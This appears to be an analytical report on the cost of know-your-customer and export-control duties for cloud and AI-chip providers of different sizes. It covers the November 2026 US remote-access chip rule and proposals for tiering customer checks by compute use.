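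According to the most useful comments, providers collected no uniform set of information before opening an account, but normally required an email address and a means of payment. The Department later wrote that many providers already collect the details it wanted. Both statements can be true, but collecting a customer's details costs much less than verifying them. A provider that has never asked who owns its customers would have to create a process for doing so.

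Commenters disagreed about how widely the rules should apply. Some wanted a broad definition of a provider, to catch as many attackers as possible, while others wanted to exclude companies that sell finished software rather than raw infrastructure. Many hoped to avoid the cost through an exemption for providers that follow a published set of best practices. Others opposed any exemption because it would leave gaps for attackers. Some doubted that the identity checks would work at all, since a skilled attacker can get round them. To address concerns about cost, the Department let each provider fit its programme to its own services and customers.

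Some commenters also warned that the power to ban accounts would drive foreign customers to providers based abroad. This would be an indirect cost, like the business a bank loses when customers abandon a long application. The loss could be worse for cloud providers than for banks, because banks in most countries follow similar rules under the FATF standards, while a foreign cloud company would have to follow the American proposal only if it resold American services.

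Commenters stood to benefit from lighter duties, and in 2021 they had no draft rule whose cost they could estimate. Their warnings therefore show which duties worried them, but not how much those duties would cost.

### The chip rule of November 2026

The rule now in force addresses a different problem, a gap in American export controls, which already restricted selling advanced AI chips to Chinese companies but not renting the same chips to them in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that gap to a 2009 official opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power remotely was not an export.

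The Commerce Department announced the new rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It is an "interim final" rule, meaning it took effect before the public could comment, and comments are due by 19 January 2027.

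The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. China, including Hong Kong, is the most important of those countries. If a data centre starts supplying such companies after it has the chips, its owner or operator must get the licence. The Commerce Department will judge applications case by case.

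"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so:

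- one H100: 990 × 16 = 15,840
- chips needed to reach the threshold: 12,000,000 / 15,840 = about 758

Newer chips are faster, so fewer of them would reach the limit.

#### What an operator has to find out

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres to investigate thoroughly whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls their customers, even through other companies. This goes further than the bank rule, which only requires banks to identify owners with at least 25 percent. Whether a licence is needed depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A small Chinese shareholding would not make a licence necessary, but the operator still has to look for it and assess its significance.

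A data centre operator in Japan that rents 1,000 H100s to an AI company registered in Singapore must trace the company's ownership to its ultimate parent. The chips provide 15.8 million units of processing performance, and the operator needs a licence to supply that much if the parent is in Hangzhou, but not if it is in Singapore. If a Chinese group buys the company a year later, the operator must have a licence to keep supplying it at that level, so one check at the start of the contract is not enough.

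The operator must also know what the customer does with the chips, because the licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 1,000 chips without a licence to recommend shoes, but not to train a general AI model. To distinguish these uses, the operator may need technical monitoring, or at least contract terms and customer questions that ordinary server rental has never required.

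Small customers can matter too, because the rule adds up computing power across a data centre and across "linked" data centres, which share work and data as a single system. If the total combines all Chinese customers, ten of them with 80 H100s each would exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the rule counts those sites together, and to consider keeping the computing power for customers from the listed countries separate. It also suggests that firms comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds up computing power.

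Investigating a customer big enough to reach the threshold alone should cost little relative to the revenue that customer brings in. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 758 of them running all year bring in about $13.3 million. Even a $10,000 investigation of the customer's ownership would cost less than 0.1 percent of that revenue. The burden is heavier if an operator has to investigate many small customers to be sure that their combined total stays below the threshold.

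Operators that already supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may face restrictions on future chip exports, a severe threat to a company whose business is renting out chips. Morrison Foerster also says the rule's statements about whether some earlier arrangements were legal are contestable, so an operator may have to pay lawyers to review past contracts as well as new ones.

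*Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia has warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits under the rule. Some operators may refuse all customers with Chinese links, just as most of the institutions in GAO's sample limited their products or customers to keep compliance costs down. They would save the cost of investigating those customers but lose business that the rule allows.

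#### Licences by country

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting requirements. A Malaysian neocloud therefore needs a licence for chips that an American hyperscaler can receive in Malaysia without one. Although the exemption is based on nationality, it will often favour the larger company.

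The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system that treated groups of countries differently. The Department had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

### Other duties and pending law

A separate rule makes customer checks a condition of some chip sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, changed how the Commerce Department reviews licence applications for certain chips going to China and Macau. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the conditions cover the know-your-customer procedures that the final recipient uses to keep unauthorised parties from accessing the chips remotely. They also require testing in an American laboratory and limit sales to China and Macau to half the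 volume sold for use in the United States.

A Chinese cloud company that wants these chips may thus have to check its customers to satisfy an American regulator. The 2024 proposal would put a similar duty on foreign resellers. In both cases, the United States uses access to its technology to make firms abroad check their customers.

Congress may add to these duties. Morales notes that a bill was pending in the Senate when Nvidia issued its warning in November 2026.

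### Which costs are fixed

The table classifies each duty by the kind of work it involves. The classifications are rough judgements, since most duties need some preparation before the first customer and some work for each customer.

| Duty | Position in late 2026 | Main type of cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, updating and certifying an identity programme | Proposed in 2024 | Fixed | A wider range of services |
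| Collecting customers' details | Proposed in 2024 | Variable, but low | New accounts |
| Verifying foreign customers and owners | Proposed in 2024 | Variable | Foreign accounts and owners per account |
| Supervising foreign resellers | Proposed; underlying order revoked | Variable | Number of resellers |
| Reporting large AI training runs | Proposed; underlying order revoked | Mostly fixed | Foreign customers training large models |
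| Applying for an exemption | Proposed in 2024 | Fixed | Complexity of the provider's systems |
| Investigating who owns chip customers | In force | Variable | Number of customers and layers of ownership |
| Measuring computing power against the threshold | In force | Mostly fixed | Number of linked data centres |
| Applying for licences to supply Chinese companies | In force | Variable | Number of such arrangements above the threshold |
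| KYC procedures for chips sold to China | In force | Mixed | Number of remote users |

Reporting on AI training is mostly a fixed cost because a provider needs a way to recognise customers who train very large models, even though few do. Similarly, small community bank B in GAO's study had to keep monitoring all year, although it filed only two suspicious activity reports.

The 2024 proposal does not require an independent audit or any general equivalent of the suspicious activity report, which are two of the larger costs of a bank's programme. The Department asked for comments on adding audits and reports of "red flags" that suggest a cyberattack. An audit would add a mostly fixed cost. Red-flag reports would require providers to investigate alerts, which accounted for most of the cost of suspicious activity reporting at the banks GAO studied.

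## How would the cost fall on neoclouds and on hyperscalers?

Customer checks would probably be a heavy burden for the smallest cloud providers and a light one for everyone else, including the large neoclouds. CoreWeave, the biggest neocloud, earns billions of dollars a quarter, so a compliance programme would take a tiny share of its revenue. For a firm that rents out a thousand chips, the same programme could use up a year's profit. There seems to be no study of what these checks cost cloud providers of different sizes, so any estimate has to combine the providers' revenue with what similar work costs banks.

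### How much the providers earn

Amazon (2026) reported third-quarter sales of $46.0 billion for Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Haranas (2026), in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*, gives the figures for the other two hyperscalers, and trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026) gives CoreWeave's. The latest figure used here for Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, is a year older and comes from TechInformed.

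| Provider | Revenue in one quarter | Yearly revenue at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0bn | $184bn |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2bn | $133bn |
| Google Cloud | $30.7bn | $123bn |
| CoreWeave | $3.66bn | $14.6bn |
| Nebius (third quarter of 2025) | $146m | $0.6bn |
| A firm with 1,000 H100 chips | $4.4m | $17.5m |

Firms of that size rarely publish accounts, so the last row is a calculation that assumes the firm rents out every chip all year at $2 an hour. On that assumption, 300 chips would bring in about $5 million a year and 5,000 chips about $88 million.

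AWS earns about 13 times as much as CoreWeave, but CoreWeave earns more than 800 times as much as the firm with 1,000 chips. The difference in size among firms that rent out AI chips is therefore far greater than the difference between the largest of them and a hyperscaler.

A neocloud can also grow out of the small group quickly. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives revenue of $229 million for 2023, $1.9 billion for 2024 and $5.1 billion for 2025, and the company expects at least $13 billion for 2026. A compliance programme costing $2 million a year would have taken 0.9 percent of its revenue in 2023 and 0.04 percent in 2025.

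Customer numbers are harder to find than revenue. CoreWeave reports that the number of customers committed to spending at least $1 million grew by about 150 percent in 2025, but a growth rate does not show how many customers would need to be checked. Any calculation of the cost of checks therefore has to assume a number of customers.

### A few customers provide most of the revenue

Microsoft provided 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, or about $3.4 billion, and no other customer reached 10 percent. Two customers provided 77 percent of revenue in 2024, and three provided 73 percent in 2023.

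CoreWeave's future revenue is spread more widely. At the start of 2025, one customer made up 85 percent of its backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts. By the end of the year, no customer made up more than 35 percent. Meta had committed to pay up to $14.2 billion and OpenAI up to $6.5 billion under orders that run into 2031.

Nebius also relied on a few very large contracts. It had signed one with Microsoft worth $17.4 billion to $19.4 billion, and Nebius (2025) announced another with Meta worth about $3 billion over five years. The Meta contract averages about $600 million a year, about as much as Nebius was then earning from all its customers.

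Identifying customers like these costs very little relative to what they pay. If CoreWeave had spent $1 million investigating Microsoft in 2025, that would have been 0.03 percent of what Microsoft paid it. But the neocloud may not know who ultimately uses the chips, since a customer such as Microsoft can run other companies' work on them.

### Three invented providers

The formula for a bank's compliance cost also works for a cloud provider. Dividing by revenue, R, gives compliance's share of revenue:

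C / R = F / R + (v × n) / R

Here F is the programme's fixed cost, v is the cost of checking one customer and n is the number of customers checked.

This example uses three invented providers: a hyperscaler with yearly revenue of $100 billion, a large neocloud with $5 billion, and a firm with about 1,100 chips and $20 million. The results are an illustration, not a forecast.

If each provider has a fixed cost of $2 million, the shares of revenue are:

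- hyperscaler: $2 million / $100 billion = 0.002%
- large neocloud: $2 million / $5 billion = 0.04%
- small provider: $2 million / $20 million = 10%

If the programme costs $150,000, the small provider pays 0.75 percent.

The cost of checking customers changes the comparison between the two larger firms. Suppose each check costs $44, as opening an account did at the largest bank GAO studied. The hyperscaler checks a million customers, the large neocloud a thousand and the small provider 200. With the $2 million fixed cost, the totals are:

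| | Hyperscaler | Large neocloud | Small provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Customer checks | $44,000,000 | $44,000 | $8,800 |
| Total | $46,000,000 | $2,044,000 | $2,008,800 |
| Share of revenue | 0.046% | 0.041% | 10.04% |

The hyperscaler and the neocloud have almost the same burden, although the hyperscaler earns 20 times as much. The neocloud spends more on its programme relative to revenue, but its customers pay an average of $5 million each, compared with $100,000 at the hyperscaler, so it has far fewer checks to make per dollar of revenue. With these customer numbers, the hyperscaler has the heavier burden whenever the fixed cost is below about $2.3 million.

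The small provider's burden is about 245 times as heavy as the neocloud's, so grouping both as neoclouds would hide the main difference. If the small provider normally keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit, the $2 million programme would use up all of that profit. The $150,000 programme would use up 7.5 percent of it, which the provider could survive.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes the assumptions. Each figure is compliance's share of revenue.

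| Assumptions | Hyperscaler | Large neocloud | Small provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2m fixed cost, $44 a check | 0.046% | 0.041% | 10.04% |
| $150,000 fixed cost, $44 a check | 0.044% | 0.004% | 0.79% |
| $2m fixed cost, $440 a check | 0.442% | 0.049% | 10.44% |
| $2m fixed cost, only a tenth of customers checked | 0.006% | 0.040% | 10.00% |
| Fixed cost that grows with revenue | 0.059% | 0.061% | 0.79% |
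| $150,000 fixed cost, 20,000 customers at the small provider | 0.044% | 0.004% | 5.15% |

The fixed cost matters most for the small provider. Cutting it from $2 million to $150,000 lowers the burden by more than nine percentage points, while making each check ten times as expensive adds only 0.4 points. The cost and number of checks matter most for the hyperscaler. The large neocloud's burden stays below 0.1 percent in every row, and its costs would have to reach $50 million a year to equal 1 percent of its revenue.

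The bank data suggest that $2 million is too high for a small provider's identity programme. The fixed items at GAO's "large bank" came to $93,160. That figure excludes most of the compliance officer's pay, so $150,000 is a more reasonable guess for a cloud provider with one full-time compliance employee. A cost near $2 million would be more likely if a rule also required specialised monitoring of how customers use the chips, or outside lawyers to trace the owners of many foreign companies.

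Assuming the same fixed cost at every provider also exaggerates the gap. GAO's "large bank" had operating costs about 19 times those of small community bank A, but its fixed compliance costs were only about five times as high. If cloud providers' fixed costs grow with revenue at the same rate, a programme that costs the small firm $150,000 would cost the large neocloud about $3 million and the hyperscaler about $15 million, the figures used in the fifth row. The small provider's burden is then about 13 times that of either larger firm, compared with about 245 times when every provider pays $2 million. The growth rate comes from only two banks, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

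The cost of checks becomes a serious problem for a small firm when it has many small customers, as in the last row. Suppose it earns its $20 million from 20,000 students and hobbyists who spend $1,000 each, instead of 200 businesses that spend $100,000 each. Checking all of them at $44 each costs $880,000, almost six times the $150,000 programme. A customer who rents one chip for ten hours at $2 an hour pays $20, less than half the cost of the check. A small provider with such customers would need cheap automated checks or an exemption for small purchases, however simple its written programme was.

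### Where the pattern from banking may not hold

#### Checks that providers already make

The calculation counts every check as new work, but all American providers must already obey sanctions rules, and a firm that takes card payments has its own reasons to look for fraud. CoreWeave says it has procedures for complying with export controls and sanctions, though it cannot be sure they are fully effective.

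Hyperscalers probably gain most from this overlap, because they have so many customers and have been checking payments for years. If existing checks covered three-quarters of the work, the invented hyperscaler's new cost per customer would fall from $44 to $11, and its total burden from 0.046 to 0.013 percent of revenue. The large neocloud makes so few checks that its burden would stay at about 0.04 percent, three times the hyperscaler's.

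CoreWeave said in its report for 2025 that the costs of complying with all government regulation had not been material to its results so far. This is consistent with the calculation, but it is weak evidence about the cost of future rules. The company warned that new policies, including export controls, might require material investment. It was still monitoring the 2024 proposal on identity checks, and it published the report before the chip rule of November 2026.

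#### Complexity

A hyperscaler sells many services, so a compliance programme that covers them all will cost more than one for a firm that only rents out chips. Fixed costs also sometimes grew faster than the business as a whole at the banks GAO studied.

Even so, complexity is unlikely to cancel the hyperscaler's advantage over the smallest firms. The small provider's $150,000 programme costs 0.75 percent of its revenue. A hyperscaler with $100 billion in revenue would have to spend $750 million a year on its programme to match that share, not counting the cost of checking customers. The two very large banks in GAO's sample spent a combined $36 million on all their AML work.

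Complexity could still be a problem for the large neoclouds. At the end of 2025 CoreWeave had 43 data centres in six countries, but only 2,189 employees. Under the chip rule, an operator with that many sites may have to work out which ones count as linked. A firm that has grown this fast may have the revenue to pay for this work before it has the staff and systems to do it well.

#### Resale

Small banks usually have to run their own compliance programmes, but under the 2024 proposal, a small cloud provider that resells a larger firm's computing power could adopt that firm's programme. If that reduced the fixed cost from $150,000 to $30,000, a reseller with $20 million in revenue would spend 0.15 percent of it on compliance instead of 0.75 percent. Small firms that own their chips have no such supplier, so they would save nothing.

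Large firms also resell computing capacity from smaller ones. CoreWeave sells to hyperscalers that compete with it, and some of its sales go through outside agents. If a hyperscaler rents chips from a neocloud and then rents them to its own customers, both firms may check the same people, or each may assume that the other has done so. Duplicate checks waste money, and missed checks could expose both firms to penalties. The neocloud is probably in the weaker position, because it can hardly demand the customer list of a company that provides two-thirds of its revenue.

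#### Delays and lost customers

A slow check can cost a firm more than the $150,000 compliance programme. If 1,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each all stand idle for a week, the firm loses $336,000. Most delays would affect only some of the chips, but a small firm that rents half its capacity to one customer is much more exposed than a hyperscaler with a million customers.

This cost depends on demand. In August 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive called its near-term capacity "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). Nebius likewise said in late 2025 that a lack of capacity had limited the size of its contract with Meta. A provider with a queue of buyers can rent its chips to someone else while it checks a new customer. But CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40 percent of their value in October 2026 as investors worried about an AI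 bubble. If demand falls, a provider will find it harder to replace customers who give up during a check.

The loss of foreign customers does not necessarily shrink as a share of revenue as a firm grows. If 5 percent of each provider's revenue came from foreign customers who would leave for a competitor abroad rather than be checked, every provider would lose 5 percent of its revenue. That is far more than the large neocloud or the hyperscaler would spend on compliance in any row of the table. A neocloud with a few large customers faces a less predictable loss, because it may lose nothing or lose a customer that provides a third of its income. However, the warnings about customers moving abroad came from firms responding to the 2021 order, and there is still no good estimate of how many would leave.

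### Would the checks make the market more concentrated?

The rules may well help the hyperscalers. A small provider whose costs rise by several percent of revenue might raise its prices, sell itself to a larger firm, or give up its own chips and become a reseller. A new firm would be in a harder position, because it has to pay for a programme before it has much revenue. With first-year revenue of $5 million, it would spend 3 percent of that on a $150,000 programme and 40 percent on a $2 million one. Banking is a partial precedent, because small banks lost some business to large ones after AML enforcement became tougher in 2012.

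The opposing view is that compliance costs too little to decide who succeeds in this market. If each chip costs $30,000, including its share of the servers and networking, a firm that wants to rent out 1,000 chips must first spend $30 million. The $150,000 programme adds half a percent to that. Even a $2 million programme would add only about 7 percent in the first year, though the firm would have to pay for it every year.

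CoreWeave would spend far more on capital than on compliance. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reports net interest of $846 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about $9 million a day. A compliance programme costing $2 million a year would equal about five hours of interest. The company also plans to invest $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026. A change in interest rates or chip prices would affect CoreWeave far more than customer checks would. But because it is making a loss, it has less room for any new cost than AWS, which made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the same quarter.

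#### What the market figures show

The three hyperscalers hold most of the cloud market, and their combined share has changed little. TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends* puts it at 61 percent in the third quarter of 2023, 62 percent a year later and 63 percent in 2025. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports 26 percent for Amazon, 19 percent for Microsoft and 16 percent for Google in the third quarter of 2026, a total of 61 percent. Rounding could explain part of the fall from 63 percent.

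Spending outside the three hyperscalers grew from about $40 billion to about $66 billion in a year, as total spending rose from $107 billion to $168 billion. SpaceX, with 3 percent of the market, and the AI developer Anthropic, with 2 percent, entered the top ten for the first time. CoreWeave also had about 2 percent. All three are new to the cloud market, but none is a small business.

The market for AI computing seems less concentrated than the cloud market as a whole. TechInsights' *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase* found that revenue from renting out AI chips was growing by more than 200 percent a year in late 2025, and that neoclouds were having a real effect on the market. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that the chip maker Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data centre equipment to hyperscalers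 in its third quarter of 2026, and $47.5 billion, or 44 percent of the total, to neoclouds and leading AI developers.

That percentage probably overstates how independent the neoclouds are. Much of the equipment CoreWeave buys serves Microsoft, which decides what to run on it. Hyperscalers also design some of their own chips, so Nvidia's sales leave out part of their capacity. The second group's share of the purchases was 45.3 percent in the second quarter and slipped in the third as Nvidia tightened its financing terms. The neoclouds therefore seem to depend on Nvidia's credit as well as on a few customers.

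None of these figures measures the effect of customer checks, because the chip rule took effect after the quarter ended. Later figures will be hard to interpret too. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, which compiled the market shares, already expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some firms to merge. If the number of neoclouds falls in 2027, compliance may explain little of the drop, just as the decline in the number of American banks had several larger causes than AML rules.

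Market share is also a poor measure of harm to the smallest firms. A provider with $20 million in yearly revenue has about 0.003 percent of the world market, so a thousand such firms would have about 3 percent. If customer checks forced half of them to close and all their customers moved to hyperscalers, the hyperscalers' combined share would rise by only about 1.5 percentage points. That share has sometimes moved more than that in a single year without any such rule.

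## How could duties on cloud providers be tiered?

Most published proposals would tier customer checks by how much computing power each customer uses, not by the size of the provider. A small provider would then have full duties only if it had a very large customer. Evidence from banking supports this approach over exempting small providers outright. However, someone would still have to detect customers who split their work across several providers, and even a minimal compliance programme has fixed costs.

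### What researchers have proposed

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, wanted American providers to carry out full checks on any customer whose total use of computing power reached a threshold. They measured use in floating-point operations, the basic calculations that an AI chip performs. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out the total without looking at a customer's data:

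operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × operations per second

The threshold would start at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Outside estimates put that at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 performs about 990 trillion a second at full speed, so the threshold equals:

2 × 10²⁵ / (990 × 10¹² × 3,600) = about 5.6 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that costs about $11 million. (Chips rarely run at full speed, so training a model of that size would cost more.)

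The provider would set warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off a customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks. These checks would be heavier than those in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, and would cover the customer's directors, the home addresses and identity numbers of its owners and key staff, the purpose of the computing, and anyone the customer was renting it out to. Egan and Heim suggested combining their scheme with the 2021 order on foreign hackers, so that everyone below the threshold would face light checks.

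They expected the burden to be low, because few customers would qualify and the providers serving them, such as Microsoft and Google, could afford to comply. That was reasonable in 2023, but a firm with 1,000 H100s could now supply the threshold amount of compute to one customer in about eight months.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a wider role for providers while the 2023 executive order was still in force. Besides checking identities, providers would protect AI models from theft, keep records of customers' use, verify what large customers were doing, and cut off those who broke the rules. The researchers thought providers could probably use technical data they already held to tell whether a customer was training a large model or running a finished one. The researchers also wanted record-keeping to cover American customers at the largest scale,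 as well as foreign ones.

Later proposals mostly still base providers' duties on the customer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that large providers refuse unverified users any computing power above set thresholds and that regulators inspect the providers' records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) dealt mainly with chip sales but extended its ideas to cloud providers in case export law came to cover them, which it partly did in November 2026.

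| Proposal or rule | Who must check | Where the line is | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Providers with enough chips for a customer to reach the line | One customer's total operations | Smaller customers, unless light checks cover them |
| Heim and colleagues | Providers able to host the most advanced AI, including for their own use | Work costing tens of millions of dollars or more | Individuals, small firms and sellers of access to ready-made models |
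| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Large providers | Set thresholds of computing power | Users below the thresholds |
| Avellar and Grunewald | Chip exporters, and perhaps cloud providers | Chips bought in a year, or chip-hours used in a quarter; numbers left open | Customers below the line |
| November 2026 chip rule | Data centres abroad, among others | 12 million units of processing performance | Customers not tied to the listed countries; recommender systems |

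The chip rule's threshold is based on computing speed and Egan and Heim's on total operations, but the two are close in size. Chips at the rule's threshold, running at full speed for a year, would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

### The provider's size or the customer's use

A provider with 1,000 H100s might have about $17.5 million in yearly revenue and twenty customers, with one renting 900 of the chips and the other nineteen sharing the rest. If the law exempted providers with revenue below $25 million, this provider would not have to check any of its customers, even the one with enough chips to train a model on GPT-4's scale. A rule based on each customer's compute use would single that customer out. That customer would reach half of Egan and Heim's threshold after about 130 days and all of it after about 260, while the other nineteen would stay far below it.

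In banking, a limit based on assets would have missed North Dade, and size limits have encouraged other banks to stop growing just below the line. The evidence that asset limits miss risky institutions comes from a few enforcement cases, while researchers have measured the effect on growth only for rules other than AML ones. A size limit would probably discourage growth less among cloud providers, because a firm growing as fast as CoreWeave would be unlikely to stop just to save the cost of a compliance officer.

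Customers might also keep their computing use just below a threshold. Egan and Heim expected few customers to be near it, since the largest AI developers use vastly more computing power than everyone else. They made that prediction about a market with a handful of such developers, and it needs to be checked against providers' billing records.

A threshold based on use also requires the provider to know which accounts belong to the same customer. If the customer with 900 chips opened nine accounts under nine company names, each account would take more than six years to reach the threshold. Every customer, including those in the lower tier, therefore needs at least a light check, enough to link accounts that share an owner, an address or a means of payment. Checking twenty customers this way takes a few days' work.

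The chip rule leaves open the related question of whether its limit applies to each customer or to all of them combined. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the limit as applying to computing power supplied to "an entity" tied to the listed countries, whereas Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". If twenty Chinese customers each rented 50 H100s from one data centre, the data centre would exceed the limit only if the rule counts their rentals together.

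### A customer who splits the job

A customer could avoid checks by splitting its purchases among cloud providers, much as people structure cash deposits to stay below a reporting threshold. If it needs 5.6 million chip-hours and buys a third from each of three providers, each provider's records show only 33 percent of the threshold, too little to trigger even the 50 percent warning. If the law exempts small providers altogether, the customer can buy from them without working out how much to buy from each.

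Some computing work is technically difficult to split between providers. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training a large system required chips in one place, so a developer could not easily run one job at three sites at once. But it can train at one provider for a few months, save the model and continue at the next. Smaller experiments and running finished models are even easier to divide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer refused by one provider can turn to several others, or to other countries, and that providers' records are not combined.

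A common register would help. If every provider reported each customer that used more than a share s of the threshold, a customer would need more than 1/s providers to stay hidden:

- s = 50%: at least three providers
- s = 10%: at least eleven providers

Small providers would also have to report, or the register would miss the firms that someone trying to evade the rules would choose. A provider with twenty customers could file a short quarterly return, probably naming only its largest customer.

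Competition law may restrict direct sharing of such information between rivals. Egan and Heim suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. Neither this nor a register would catch a customer who used a different, well-disguised shell company at each provider.

The chip rule has a similar loophole, because it adds up computing power only within one data centre or across linked ones. A Chinese company could apparently rent 500 H100s from each of two unconnected operators, and neither would reach the limit.

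### Fear of gaps and fear of concentration

People who oppose exemptions can point to how little anyone now knows about cloud customers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* recounts that Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon Web Services. This came to light only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in June that providers probably know something about their largest customers, but that this informal knowledge does not replace verification and reporting. The Shenzhen case supports requiring checks, but it is weak evidence against exempting small providers because Amazon is the largest provider.

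The opposing fear is that equal duties will help the hyperscalers. In the earlier example, a $2 million programme cost a small provider 10 percent of its revenue and a large neocloud 0.04 percent. Heim and colleagues expected only a limited effect on competition, but they assumed that the duties would apply only to providers able to host the largest AI projects. A rule that made every provider investigate every customer would remove that exemption for smaller providers.

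*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) addresses both concerns by proposing a package of federal legislation that combines customer checks with rules to separate the hyperscalers' businesses and make it easier to switch providers. Competition law would then deal with concentration, and small firms would not need an exemption from the checks. But Congress could pass the checks without the competition rules.

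Exempting small customers adds little risk if only very large training projects are dangerous. But Egan and Heim acknowledged that some models that could help with biological or chemical weapons need far less computing power, and that a threshold low enough to catch them would burden many harmless customers. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that someone could also misuse a finished model by running it very intensively, which may not look unusual to a provider.

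The same paper cites an objection that customer checks conflict with privacy law. Heim and colleagues reply that such laws mainly protect individuals, while the customers that matter here are companies. This only partly answers the objection, because full checks would collect the home addresses and birth dates of the companies' owners.

### A minimum programme

GAO found that a full AML programme cost the two smallest credit unions in its sample about $15,000 a year each, but it did not assess the quality of the programmes.

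A small cloud provider could likewise have a part-time compliance officer and a yearly outside test. A rough budget for the provider with twenty customers might be:

- officer, 400 hours a year at $60: $24,000
- outside test, at the average for GAO's nine smaller institutions: $14,000
- tracing the owners of twenty customers, at $1,000 each: $20,000

The total is $58,000, or 0.33 percent of revenue. If the provider traced only its largest customer's owners and ran a $44 check on each of the others, it would still spend about $40,000, because the officer and the test are fixed costs. A regulator could cut the cost further by requiring the officer and the test only once a customer reached half the threshold. The provider would then have about 130 days to put them in place before that customer reached the full threshold.

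The weak point is the officer's independence, because a part-time employee may hesitate to report a customer that brings in about nine-tenths of this provider's revenue. The outside tester is therefore the main safeguard. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security accredit auditors, who would also look for firms that had deliberately avoided learning about their customers. No such accreditation exists yet, and inspections can be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment alleging that men linked to the server maker Super Micro used non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in place of servers already smuggled to China.

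### A shared or public checking service

Few small banks shared compliance work when regulators first encouraged it, partly because each bank stayed liable for mistakes. A public screening service would spare small cloud providers from having to find partners. A provider with twenty customers would enter their names and receive the names of each customer's owners, along with any matches on sanctions or export lists.

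The case for this rests mostly on analogy, but GAO found that a small credit union using software to search FinCEN's lists spent a tiny fraction of what a similar one spent searching by hand.

A screening service depends on accurate data. Egan and Heim hoped that FinCEN's ownership database would help expose shell companies, but American companies no longer have to report to it. Commercial screening platforms could fill part of the gap. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Bureau may eventually need to accredit them, and warn that platforms with incomplete or outdated data could fail to identify owners hidden behind complicated structures. If every small provider used the same platform, one such mistake would let the same customer into all of them. A provider might also accept a clean result without further scrutiny, much as North Dade relied on its vendor's checks. A hyperscaler should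 not run the service, because small rivals would have to give it their customer lists.

### One form and one examiner

Four federal agencies examine American banks, and small banks have long complained that examiners hold them to large banks' standards. There seems to be no estimate of how much a single examining agency would save, so the lesson for cloud providers is an analogy.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a standard form on which a firm confirms that it has screened a customer, verified the owners and resolved any warning signs. Firms would upload the forms to one government platform. Software would compare them with export licences and shipping records to find missing forms, and officials would review the high-risk cases. The provider with twenty customers would fill in at most twenty forms and would not need a lawyer to work out what to ask customers.

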